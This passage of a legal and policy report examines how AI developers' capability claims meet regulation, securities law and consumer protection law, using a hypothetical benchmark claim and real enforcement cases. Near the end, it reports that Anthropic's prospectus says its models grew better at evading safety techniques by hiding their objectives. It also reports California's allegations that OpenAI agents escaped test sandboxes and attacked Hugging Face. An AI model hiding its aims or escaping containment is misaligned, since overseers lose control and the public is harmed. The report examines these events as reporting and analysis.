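Overstatement can also lead governments to spend money on the wrong problem. A government that believed Mythos Preview's main advance was in finding flaws might pay for more scanning. But Epoch AI's review suggests that the clearer advance was in exploiting flaws, which leaves defenders less time to install fixes. If so, the money would probably do more good helping maintainers and users fix known flaws faster. Similarly, an education ministry might mistakenly close programming courses if it believed the invented company's claim to match expert engineers.

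Understatement delays action, and the delay may go unnoticed until something goes wrong, whereas companies complain about the cost of a rule as soon as it applies to them. Officials who accepted that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5, based on tests of the weaker early version, might not have warned hospitals and power companies to patch faster. The sceptics who made that comparison didn't need to mislead anyone, because they were using the results available to them.

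### Whether companies use capability claims to shape regulation

Developers know more than anyone else about their unreleased models, so officials often have to rely on them for facts. Some critics argue that companies exploit this by stressing whichever abilities lead to the rules they want. *Experts don't trust tech CEOs on AI, survey shows* quotes one version of this argument, that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support regulation to lock out new competitors who would struggle to comply. A large company can spread the cost of a licence or an audit over far more customers than a startup can.

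Another version is that companies talk about distant catastrophes to avoid dealing with present harms. An essay published by Flux asked why "Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork" and suggested that warning of a hypothetical threat demands less sacrifice than fixing existing problems. The editors of *Nature* complained in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts.

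Many Americans share the suspicion. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought that the rules AI companies propose for themselves are mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they are mainly meant to protect the public. Another 15% saw both motives equally, and the rest were unsure. The survey can't show whether the distrust is deserved, but it suggests that companies would have trouble using such proposals to win over the public.

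Critics would need to show that officials believed a company's claim, that they adopted a rule because of it, and that the rule helped the company to prove that it had shaped regulation in this way. The Mythos case provides only part of that evidence. Officials took the danger seriously, but New York's letter was addressed to financial firms and the executive order's early-access scheme was voluntary, so neither put a new legal burden on Anthropic's smaller rivals. The order did give developers some influence, since those who join the scheme can help choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a model, and industry leaders have a role in the clearinghouse.

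The June suspension is weak evidence about what Anthropic intended in April. It hurt Anthropic by taking away its two newest models three days after launch, a result that a company that only wanted to profit from fear would hardly have chosen. But a lobbying strategy that backfired could have led to the same result.

There is also little evidence that talk of catastrophe distracts people from immediate problems. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign of this among the public, and such talk has not persuaded all lawmakers. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords concluded that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophic risks altogether. The complaint may still be true of a government that has spent its time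 on distant risks, but showing that would require studying what officials worked on and what they dropped.

Claims about AI's benefits can also be used to resist regulation. Donald Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have argued that the US could lose its lead over China if it adopts rules, although voters in Change Research's survey preferred rules even if that happened. Engagious also tried an optimistic script that promised great gains in health, food production and the economy, but participants did not believe many of its claims. Legislators may be more receptive than focus groups, particularly if a company offers to build a data center in their district.

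Anthropic stood to gain from a reputation for building the most powerful models, but outside tests confirmed much of what it had said about Mythos Preview. Officials who can test a model themselves have less need to guess at the developer's motives. Under the June order, however, developers can decline to give the government early access, and a developer that was understating its model's abilities would have the most reason to decline.

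## Securities law and statements to investors

AI developers that sell shares must comply with securities law, whereas the US government's testing scheme is voluntary. Investors can sue a company that misled them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring civil cases, and the Justice Department can prosecute deliberate fraud. These laws apply to private startups raising money as well as to companies on a stock exchange. But they protect people who buy or sell securities, so a customer who paid for a disappointing model has to rely on other laws.

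### The invented claim as a securities fraud case

Investors usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued in 1942. It forbids false statements of material fact, and statements that mislead by omission, in connection with the purchase or sale of securities. Suppose the invented company is publicly traded, and investors bought its shares after it advertised a model that "resolves 80% of real software issues, matching expert engineers". They would have to prove that the statement was false or misleading, that it was material, that the company acted with scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness), that they relied on the statement, and that they suffered a loss.

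The advertisement is at best a half-truth because it left out the eight attempts and the hidden tests, although the company would say that its model did solve 80% of the benchmark's tasks. The comparison with engineers is harder to defend because nobody tested any engineers. Addressing the advertisement to customers rather than investors isn't always a defence. In a 1998 case about the drug maker Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court in New York held that advertisements in medical journals could support a claim if market professionals used them to value the company's shares.

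A statement is material if a reasonable investor would probably think that it significantly changed the overall picture. The difference between 62% and 80% could easily be material for a startup whose only product is the coding model, but perhaps not for a conglomerate that sells many other products. If the company's system card gave the number of attempts, the company could also argue that investors already knew the truth. The Chinese studies found that share prices rose briefly when firms talked more about AI, so investors seem to care about AI claims in general.

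Scienter means an intent to deceive or, in most US courts, recklessness. It is often the hardest element to prove. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors' complaints must state facts that create a "strong inference" of scienter. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation.

The company's report to its regulator would be the investors' best evidence, because it shows that someone at the company knew about the 62% when the advertisement appeared. The company might reply that its marketing staff never saw the report, or that they honestly thought eight attempts was a normal way to measure a model. Investors might not know the report exists. The 1995 act normally prevents them from demanding a company's documents until a judge allows the case to go ahead, so until then they depend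 on leaks, former employees and journalists for evidence.

Investors who never saw the advertisement can still show that they relied on it. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that the price of a widely traded share reflects public statements, and that anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly. The company can defeat the presumption by showing that its claim did not affect the price. A private startup has no such market price, so its investors must show that they relied on the claim themselves.

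Finally, the investors must prove that the deception caused them a loss. If they paid too much but sold at the same inflated price, and the truth never came out, they have not met this requirement. Suppose the shares fall from $50 to $44 on the day a newspaper publishes the 62% figure. If the shares of similar companies fell by 4% that day, the wider market probably explains $2 of the fall, leaving $4 per share to claim. The investors would have a harder case if the same article revealed that the company had lost its biggest customer.

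The SEC does not have to prove that investors relied on a statement or lost money because of it. Under Rule 10b-5 it must still prove scienter, meaning an intent to deceive or recklessness, but it can use other provisions against companies that were only careless when selling securities.

### Vague praise and checkable claims

A company can often defeat a claim at an early stage by arguing that its words were puffery, too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. In 2023, a federal court in Ohio held that investors could not sue Upstart, a company that uses AI to assess borrowers, over its description of its AI as "fairly magical", because this was puffery. But they could sue over its claim to have a significant advantage over models based on FICO scores, the standard American credit ratings. Lenders can test that claim, unlike the first, by comparing how well the models predict which borrowers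 will repay.

A federal court in Michigan drew a similar line in 2025, in a suit over Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business. It held that "Level 4" was actionable but "fully driverless" was not. Level 4 is a grade on a scale published by the engineering body SAE International, so investors can compare the claim with a definition. A Level 4 car does all the driving within set conditions, such as a mapped area, without needing a person to take over. "Fully driverless" is more specific than praise like "fairly magical", but its everyday meaning is loose enough to fit a car with an empty driver's seat and staff who sometimes help remotely.

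Judges at this stage assume the investors' allegations are true and ask whether they would be enough to win, so neither court decided that the company had misled anyone.

OpenAI's "world's most intelligent model" is probably puffery by this standard, but the invented company's 80% figure is not. That company's comparison with engineers looks more like Upstart's comparison with FICO-based models than like a boast about magic. Companies therefore have a reason to be vague, because general praise is legally safer than a specific figure.

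Judges assume that sensible investors ignore grand phrases, though some investors may not. Companies need figures to persuade careful buyers, and a precise claim such as "Solved 62% of FixTest issues on the first attempt" would give shareholders little to sue over if it were accurate and complete.

### Opinions, silence and forecasts

The invented company could still be liable if it wrote "we believe our model matches expert engineers". Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Omnicare* (2015), an opinion can create liability if the speaker does not hold it, if it contains a false statement of fact, or if it misleads investors about its basis. The case involved a pharmacy company that had said it believed its contracts were lawful. The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Investors would expect such a company to have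 taken legal advice, and they would likewise expect a company that compares its model with engineers to have tested some engineers. *Omnicare* concerned share offering documents, but many courts apply the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

Saying nothing is usually safe under Rule 10b-5. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors alleged that an infrastructure company had not told them how a coming limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened its storage business. The Supreme Court unanimously held that silence alone does not violate the part of the rule about misleading statements, even if another SEC rule required the company to disclose the information. Investors need to show a half-truth, which the Court illustrated with a child who ate a whole cake and tells his parents he had dessert.

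The invented company created the legal risk by publishing its 80% coding score without the number of attempts. If it had published no score, its shareholders would have had no claim under this part of the rule. The decision therefore gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend omitting a benchmark altogether, which would leave outsiders with even less to check.

The 1995 act gives listed companies a "safe harbour" for forecasts if they label them as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, investors must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The invented company could therefore say that its next model "should solve 90% of these issues next year" with little risk if it explained the main obstacles. The safe harbour does not cover the claim that the present model resolves 80%.

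The safe harbour also doesn't cover initial public offerings (IPOs), in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time. Congress gave less protection to companies with no record of public reporting. Judges can still consider a company's warnings when deciding whether a forecast in an IPO document misled investors. The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits, so it doesn't restrict the SEC.

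### Errors in share offering documents

A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement with the SEC. This statement includes the prospectus that investors read. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable for material errors in the registration statement, even if they were honest mistakes.

| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any statement connected with trading in securities | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
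| Who can sue | People who bought or sold the securities | People who bought shares issued under that document |
| Company's state of mind | Intent or, in most courts, recklessness | Irrelevant |
| Silence | Not enough alone | Enough if the rules required disclosure |
| Reliance | Required, but courts often presume it for listed shares | Usually not required |
| Cause of the loss | Investors must prove it | The company must prove that something else caused the fall |
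| Safe harbour for forecasts | Available to listed companies | Not available for an IPO |

Suppose the invented company puts its 80% claim in the prospectus for its IPO and sells shares at $20. A staff member had copied the figure from a slide without realising that it came from eight attempts. This mistake might defeat the investors' case under Rule 10b-5, but it is no defence for the company under Section 11. If the shares are worth $14 when the investors sue, they can claim up to $6 a share, less any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can escape liability by proving that they made a reasonable investigation, so they have a good reason to ask how many attempts the model had.

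However, Section 11 covers a narrow set of statements. If the 80% figure appeared only in an advertisement, the investors would have to rely on Rule 10b-5 or another law. Section 11 also requires them to show that their shares came from the offering, which can be difficult once other shares are trading.

### Why investors rarely sue over understatement

Securities law can apply to a company that makes itself look worse than it is. The investors in *Basic* sold their shares after the company denied being in merger talks, and they complained that the denial had made them sell too cheaply. In principle, someone who sold shares in an AI developer because it falsely denied having a powerful new model could bring the same kind of claim.

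Such cases are likely to be rare. When a hidden ability is revealed, the share price will often rise, so current shareholders gain and only those who sold have a complaint. A company that says nothing about an internal model hasn't told a half-truth. An understated report sent in confidence to a regulator can't mislead the market, because investors never see it. The regulator isn't buying shares either, so only other laws can penalise the invented company for sending it only the 62% figure.

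Investors are more likely to sue if a company plays down a danger and its shares fall when the danger becomes clear. *AI-related securities litigation* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, reviews 87 American class actions about AI disclosures filed between 2021 and March 2026. In 24 of them, investors complained about companies' warnings of AI-related risks. Some said a company had described a problem as possible when it had already happened. A successful suit would compensate shareholders for the fall in share price, but not people harmed by the model. If a dangerous ability made a company more valuable, its shareholders would have little reason to sue.

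### SEC and criminal cases

The SEC brought its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two small investment advisers. Delphia had claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big" (Fortune, 2024), and Global Predictions had also made false claims about using AI. Both settled, paying a total of $400,000 in penalties, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). The SEC used the law on investment advisers, which let it bring these charges without proving intent.

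In January 2025, the SEC took its first such action against a public company, Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. According to the consultancy StoneTurn, the SEC compared Presto's public claims with the system's performance data. Presto had not disclosed that another company owned the speech-recognition technology it was using, or that the system needed a lot of human help.

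On April 9, 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors in New York filed parallel cases against Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate. These were the first AI-washing cases under the second Trump administration, according to Leiva, Kernisky and Magee (2025) of the law firm Holland & Knight. Saniger allegedly told investors that the app completed over 90% of purchases automatically, when the true rate was close to zero and people were doing the work. *What a Criminal Wire Fraud Charge Over “AI” Teaches Every Fintech Founder* says he raised more than $42 million. Nate was a private company, so the case also shows that securities law applies to startups that aren't publicly traded. The charges remain allegations unless the authorities prove them or Saniger admits them.

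An earlier case is closer to the invented company's because it also involved a performance figure. Kubient, an advertising technology company, claimed in its IPO documents that its AI prevented about 300% more advertising fraud than competing products. The SEC said Kubient had analysed no actual data to support this. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that Kubient's former chief executive pleaded guilty in a separate criminal case and received a sentence of a year and a day. The invented company did run a test, so prosecutors would find it much harder to show that its staff meant to deceive.

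More recent SEC cases have had less to do with what AI can do. In August 2026, the startup GenesisAI and its founder settled charges about projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) described an alleged $12.5 million fraud built around a fake AI trading platform. The SEC sued over it that autumn. The people behind it allegedly posed as advisers from real financial firms in WhatsApp groups.

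None of these cases concerned a leading developer's benchmark score, but the SEC has said it is watching AI companies more closely. David Woodcock, its enforcement director, told Reuters on October 30, 2026 that the agency's main concern was whether "people are making accurate disclosures about material information". If they were not, he said, "enforcement will be present". Prentice (2026), in *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*, linked his remarks to investors' fears of an AI bubble and of circular deals, in which AI companies fund one another's purchases. Woodcock did not name any companies, so the interview doesn't show that the SEC is investigating anyone's claims about a model.

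The agency is also bringing fewer cases. It filed 348 enforcement actions in the financial year that ended in September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The SEC's leaders say they don't judge success by the number of cases. Woodcock's priorities are fraud, market manipulation and other serious abuses, particularly those that hurt ordinary investors. An outright fake like the trading platform fits those priorities better than a dispute about how many attempts a model had.

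More specific disclosure rules might help, but the SEC has none for AI. Its staff said in June 2024 that they would look for a "reasonable basis" behind companies' claims about AI's prospects, but EconoTimes notes that this statement created no new obligations. In December 2025, an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and explain its material effects on their business. Even if the SEC adopted the recommendation, the invented company could define AI properly and still omit the eight attempts.

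### Lawsuits by shareholders

Shareholders now bring AI cases much more often than the SEC does. In the first half of 2026, they filed 15 class actions related to AI, almost as many as the 16 in all of 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026). The 15 cases accounted for 13% of the main class-action filings but 73% of the alleged losses, or $385 billion out of $529 billion.

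The dollar figure is a poor measure of how much harm false statements did. For each lawsuit, Cornerstone Research counts the drop in the company's market value around the day the investors say the truth came out. If a company worth $3 trillion falls by 5% that day, the total rises by $150 billion, even if most of the drop had other causes and the suit later fails.

A few giant companies can therefore dominate the result. A broader measure from Cornerstone Research counts the fall from a company's highest value during the period in dispute. On that measure, two lawsuits made up $1,235 billion of the $1,349 billion for all 15 AI cases. In Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings Surge in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the Stanford law professor Joseph Grundfest cites this imbalance as evidence of how much a few large cases can influence the totals.

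Many of the lawsuits are not about AI washing at all. Seven of the 15 concerned the development of AI, while others involved data centres or hardware. CRA sorted its 87 cases by what the investors alleged, and many fell into more than one group:

| Allegation | Cases out of 87 |
|---|---|
| Misleading claims about demand, sales or business results from AI | 67 |
| AI washing | 37 |
| Hidden limits or failures of the AI | 25 |
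| Poor warnings about AI-related risks | 24 |
| Misleading claims about AI research or investment | 19 |
| False claims about tests of the AI | 7 |
| Hidden costs of AI projects | 6 |
| Undisclosed use of AI | 1 |

CRA's totals differ from Cornerstone Research's because the two define an AI-related case differently. CRA counted 21 cases in 2025, for example. Both sets of figures show that AI lawsuits have become common, but they don't measure how often AI companies mislead investors about their models, since a company with an excellent model can still exaggerate its sales.

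The seven cases about tests are the most relevant to capability statements. In one, investors sued Evolv, which sells AI weapon scanners. They alleged that the public version of an outside test report differed from the one Evolv received privately, and that Evolv had not disclosed its role in shaping the public version. The invented company also has a public figure and a private one, but it ran the test itself.

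In a more typical AI-washing case, investors alleged that the property company Opendoor said its algorithm set house prices without human intervention, when people were making the decisions because the algorithm was "largely inaccurate". Corporate Compliance Insights treats the case as one of the main private lawsuits over AI washing.

A lawsuit doesn't by itself show that a company misled investors. Lawyers often sue soon after a sharp fall in a share price, before anyone has tested the allegations. Historically, judges have dismissed roughly half of securities class actions, and companies have settled nearly all the rest. A settlement doesn't show that the company misled anyone either, because companies often pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial. Most of the AI cases are recent, so it is too early to know how investors will fare when they sue over claims about AI capabilities.

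### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed for an IPO on October 26, 2026. The first page of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the SEC has not passed judgment on "the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Anthropic (2026) announced that the registration took effect on November 18 and that the shares were due to start trading on Nasdaq the next day. The sale closed on November 20. According to Anthropic (2026), it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion in total.

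Anthropic is now liable under Section 11 for material errors in the registration statement as it stood on November 18, even if they were honest mistakes. Damages can't exceed the offering price, so the theoretical limit is $93.5 billion. Courts would award close to that only if the shares became almost worthless and Anthropic could not show that something other than the errors caused the loss.

Launch posts and system cards are separate from the registration statement, so an error in the post on Claude Fable 5.2, for instance, would not normally create liability under Section 11. But because the company's shares now trade publicly, anyone who buys them can argue that a false launch post inflated the price, even if they never read it. Before the IPO, an investor would have had to show that they personally relied on the post.

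Anthropic also had to describe its plans without the safe harbour. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reported that the company wants Claude to become millions of autonomous collaborators handling assignments that last for weeks. Failing to reach this goal would not in itself make the company's statement false. Investors would have a better case if staff had known the plan was unrealistic when the registration took effect, or if the registration document had left out a serious obstacle. Anthropic did disclose some obstacles, including that human reviewers may be unable to keep up with its agents.

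*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that there might be no insurer able to cover a catastrophe. Nolan counted about 94 pages of threats to the business in the roughly 300-page filing.

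Companies have a legal reason to warn of dangers in a prospectus, because an investor will struggle to claim that a company hid a danger it had described. This weakens the argument that Anthropic warns of catastrophe only to advertise its power. It also makes the warnings in a prospectus weak evidence of how worried the company is.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down the danger "quite a lot" (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary ones. He suspects that it wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

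Nolan and Mowshowitz use different standards. The warnings are extraordinary compared with those in other prospectuses, but they seem mild compared with Dario Amodei's views. According to Nolan, Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor could read "could pose" existential risks as a one-in-a-million chance.

Even so, a shareholder would have trouble basing a lawsuit on Mowshowitz's criticism. Anthropic disclosed the danger, Amodei's estimate is an opinion, and he had already made it public. Securities law also compensates shareholders when their shares lose value, which is of little use in the outcome that worries Mowshowitz most.

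A narrower complaint would have a better chance. Anthropic wrote that its ability to measure how well its models' aims match what it intends "may decline". If evidence emerged that this ability had already declined badly by November 18, investors could argue that "may" was a half-truth. Given the November reports about Anthropic's stronger internal models, they could also ask what the company knew when it sold the shares. But investors would have to show that the registration statement was misleading or left out something it had to include. A difference between what a company tells investors and what it writes in its safety reports could be evidence of this.

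No shareholder suit over the offering seems to have become public by early December. This is only weak evidence that the prospectus was accurate, because investors seldom sue before the share price has fallen sharply, and they generally have a year to sue after discovering an error.

OpenAI has not yet sold shares to the public. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing that year because of unfinished work on safety. On November 18, he repeated that OpenAI planned to go public eventually but gave no date, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026). Rule 10b-5 already covers what OpenAI tells its private investors, but outsiders can't compare its launch posts with a prospectus until OpenAI files one publicly.

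## Consumer protection law and advertising claims

Customers disappointed by a model, unlike investors in its maker, rely mainly on consumer protection law. The main US rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce it, so customers can't sue under it themselves. But every state has a similar law, and those laws often let customers sue.

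### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC presumes that an explicit claim about what a product does is material. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money, so it has a much easier task than investors suing under Rule 10b-5.

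The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves, so a literally true advertisement can still be deceptive. A reasonable buyer who reads that the invented company's model "resolves 80% of real software issues, matching expert engineers" would expect it to fix about eight of their next ten issues. The buyer would have no reason to suspect that the model made eight attempts at each issue and that the company used hidden tests to pick the one that worked.

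When a company aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC asks how reasonable members of that group would understand it. The invented company could argue that programmers know benchmark scores come with conditions. But its advertisement doesn't mention a benchmark, and the manager who pays for the software may not be a programmer. Disclosing the eight attempts in a footnote might not protect the company either, because the FTC does not accept that fine print corrects a misleading headline. Puffery does not create liability here, just as it does not in securities law.

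### What evidence the invented company would need

Under the FTC's substantiation rule, a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before publishing it. A company that tests a claim only after advertising it breaks the rule, even if the test supports the claim. If an advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, as in "tests show", the company must have that proof.

In other cases, the amount of evidence required depends on factors the FTC listed in a 1972 case about a Pfizer sunburn treatment: the type of product, the type of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. Testing a coding model is cheap compared with testing a drug, and experts would expect to know the number of attempts behind a score. Both factors suggest that the FTC would expect more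 than a favorable benchmark run.

The invented company's benchmark run supports only a claim about the benchmark. To advertise that its model solves 80% of "real software issues", the company should test the version it sells on issues like those its customers bring, allowing as many attempts as a customer would normally make. To keep the claim of "matching expert engineers", it must also test expert engineers on the same issues.

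The sample must also be large enough. If the company tested its model on 500 randomly chosen issues, the model would need to solve about 414 of them (82.8%) for the company to be 95% confident that the true rate was at least 80%. No FTC rule requires this calculation, but a company that had done it would be in a strong position to defend its claim.

Nobody can say exactly what the FTC would accept. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for AI performance claims were still developing and would probably require information about how the company trained and tested the model. The company could avoid most of this uncertainty by advertising "Solved 62% of FixTest issues on the first attempt", a claim it can already support.

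### DoNotPay, Workado and other FTC cases

The FTC has settled four cases over claims about what an AI product could do, so no court ruled on the evidence in them.

| Company and product | Advertised claim | What the FTC alleged | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay, online legal service | "The world's first robot lawyer" | The company never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's | $193,000, notice to past subscribers, no such claims without evidence |
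| Evolv, weapon scanners | Detects weapons while ignoring harmless items | The scanners missed some weapons and flagged ordinary belongings | Some schools could cancel their contracts; no unsupported claims |
| accessiBe, website software | Makes any website meet accessibility guidelines | The software often failed to do so | $1 million, no such claims without evidence |
| Workado, detector of AI-written text | 98% accuracy | Accuracy was about 53% on non-academic text | No claims without evidence, notice to customers |

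The FTC announced its case against DoNotPay in September 2024 and finalized the settlement in February 2025. It alleged that DoNotPay had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents and advice. This case is the closest to the invented company's comparison with engineers, because DoNotPay also compared its product with a profession without testing the comparison. The FTC didn't need to show that a lawyer would have done better.

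According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), Workado advertised its detector as over 98% accurate across all types of AI-generated text. The FTC alleged that the underlying model worked well only on academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing text. The FTC's consumer protection director, Chris Mufarrige, compared the product to a coin toss. Even high accuracy on academic essays would not have supported the 98% claim.

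The proposed order required Workado to describe its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about a detector's effectiveness. A similar order would force the invented company to reveal its eight attempts almost as soon as it advertised the 80%. The FTC later gave the settlement final approval, but the order binds only Workado, so other companies that sell detectors can keep advertising 99% until someone challenges them.

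These settlements are a weak deterrent because a company normally pays no fine for its first breach of Section 5. Workado's settlement included no payment, although the company could face a penalty of up to $53,088 for each later violation of the order. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court also ended the agency's most common method of recovering customers' money. A company that expects a quick sale or a new funding round may decide that a misleading claim is worth the risk.

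### Why the FTC set aside the Rytr order

The FTC announced its case against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant, alongside cases against DoNotPay and three other companies. It objected to a feature that wrote customer reviews, because subscribers could use it to produce detailed reviews of things that had never happened. Rytr agreed to stop offering the feature. The commissioners had voted 3–2 to bring the case, and Andrew Ferguson, who voted against it, became the FTC's chairman in 2025.

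In December 2025, the FTC set the order aside by a vote of 2–0. It decided that the facts in its own complaint did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Mufarrige argued that the agency should not condemn a service merely because somebody could misuse it. The law firm Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concluded that the agency would now want evidence of consumer harm before calling an AI product unfair.

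The FTC's case against Rytr was about what customers might do with its tool, not about whether the company had exaggerated what the tool could do. The reversal therefore limits cases based on potential misuse but does not affect cases about false advertising. The agency wrote that it would still pursue companies that deceive consumers about the capabilities of their AI. The decision does not help the invented company, but a developer that sells a model open to misuse has less reason to worry about the FTC. The reversal also shows that whether a settlement lasts can depend on who sits on the commission.

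### A hallucination rate in Texas

State attorneys general can bring similar cases under their own laws. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty. It agreed either to explain what any such figure meant and how it was calculated, or to have an independent auditor check the claim.

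A rate that low is very hard to establish. If reviewers check *n* summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. To support "less than 1 in 100,000", they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors, and if they found one, they would have to check many more.

The figure also depends on what counts as "severe", just as the legal research vendors' promises depended on what counted as a hallucination. A hospital can't compare two products if each company chooses its own definition, so the duty to explain the figure may have helped buyers more than a fine would have.

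### The FTC's draft on suppressed accuracy

The FTC released a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* on July 1, 2026. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to address state laws that, in the order's words, require companies to alter the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The FTC argues in the draft that a company may also deceive consumers if it steers its model towards ideological aims without telling them. Under this theory, the company's motive is irrelevant, so obeying a state law would not be a defence, though clear disclosure could be.

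The FTC believes that AI companies have promised, openly or by implication, the most accurate output their technology and resources allow (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The agency adds that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time. That figure suggests that errors can do harm, but it is weak evidence of what people believe about a developer's aims, because people also skip checking to save time.

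Many critics object to the FTC's idea of accuracy. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* accuses the agency of treating any attempt to reduce bias as a loss of accuracy. If an employer trains a hiring model on its managers' past decisions, the model may be very good at predicting whom those managers would have hired but poor at predicting who would do the job well. Correcting it for bias could make it worse at predicting the managers' choices and better at predicting job performance. Zweifel-Keegan also noted that "accuracy" could mean fidelity to the training data or to the world.

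EFF (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the FTC would violate the First Amendment by judging which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that the agency cannot override state laws that Congress has left in place. It also argued that vague wording would help officials pressure developers informally. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations joined, also urged the agency to withdraw the draft.

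Public comments closed on July 31, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal a month later. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is the least binding form of guidance an agency issues. The draft wouldn't help a customer of the invented company, whose complaint is about ordinary exaggeration. But if the FTC is right that AI advertising implies a promise of accuracy, a company that knows its model often makes things up has reason to worry about breaking that promise too. The agency did not draw this conclusion, and according to Board Stewardship's *FTC Proposes AI Accuracy Policy Under Consumer Protection Law*, it does not regard hallucinations as automatic violations.

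### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* challenges OpenAI's assurances about how it develops and tests its models. California alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public by claiming that:

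- it used appropriate safeguards throughout development;
- it monitored its models robustly, and kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight;
- it tested models in sandboxes, or sealed research environments, secure enough to stop them from getting out and doing damage.

California alleges that OpenAI in fact removed protections from models during experiments, broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

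According to the state, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported. The gap alone doesn't prove deception. If OpenAI presented the 27 as the full list, the list was false. If it described them as examples, or used a narrower definition of losing control, the state would have to show that readers were still misled. California also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, which would make the true number harder to establish.

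The state relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the attorney general must show that the public was likely to be deceived, but doesn't have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone or that any particular customer relied on its words. The state also argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a claim about danger that doesn't depend on any statement.

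OpenAI may argue that people choose ChatGPT for its answers and pay little attention to how the company seals off its research computers. It might also argue that some of the assurances were contributions to public debate, not advertising. *Kasky v. Nike* (2002) weakens the second argument. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that Nike's public defence of conditions in its suppliers' factories could count as commercial speech, although much of it appeared in press releases and letters. By the same reasoning, a system card or a blog post about safety could fall under consumer law.

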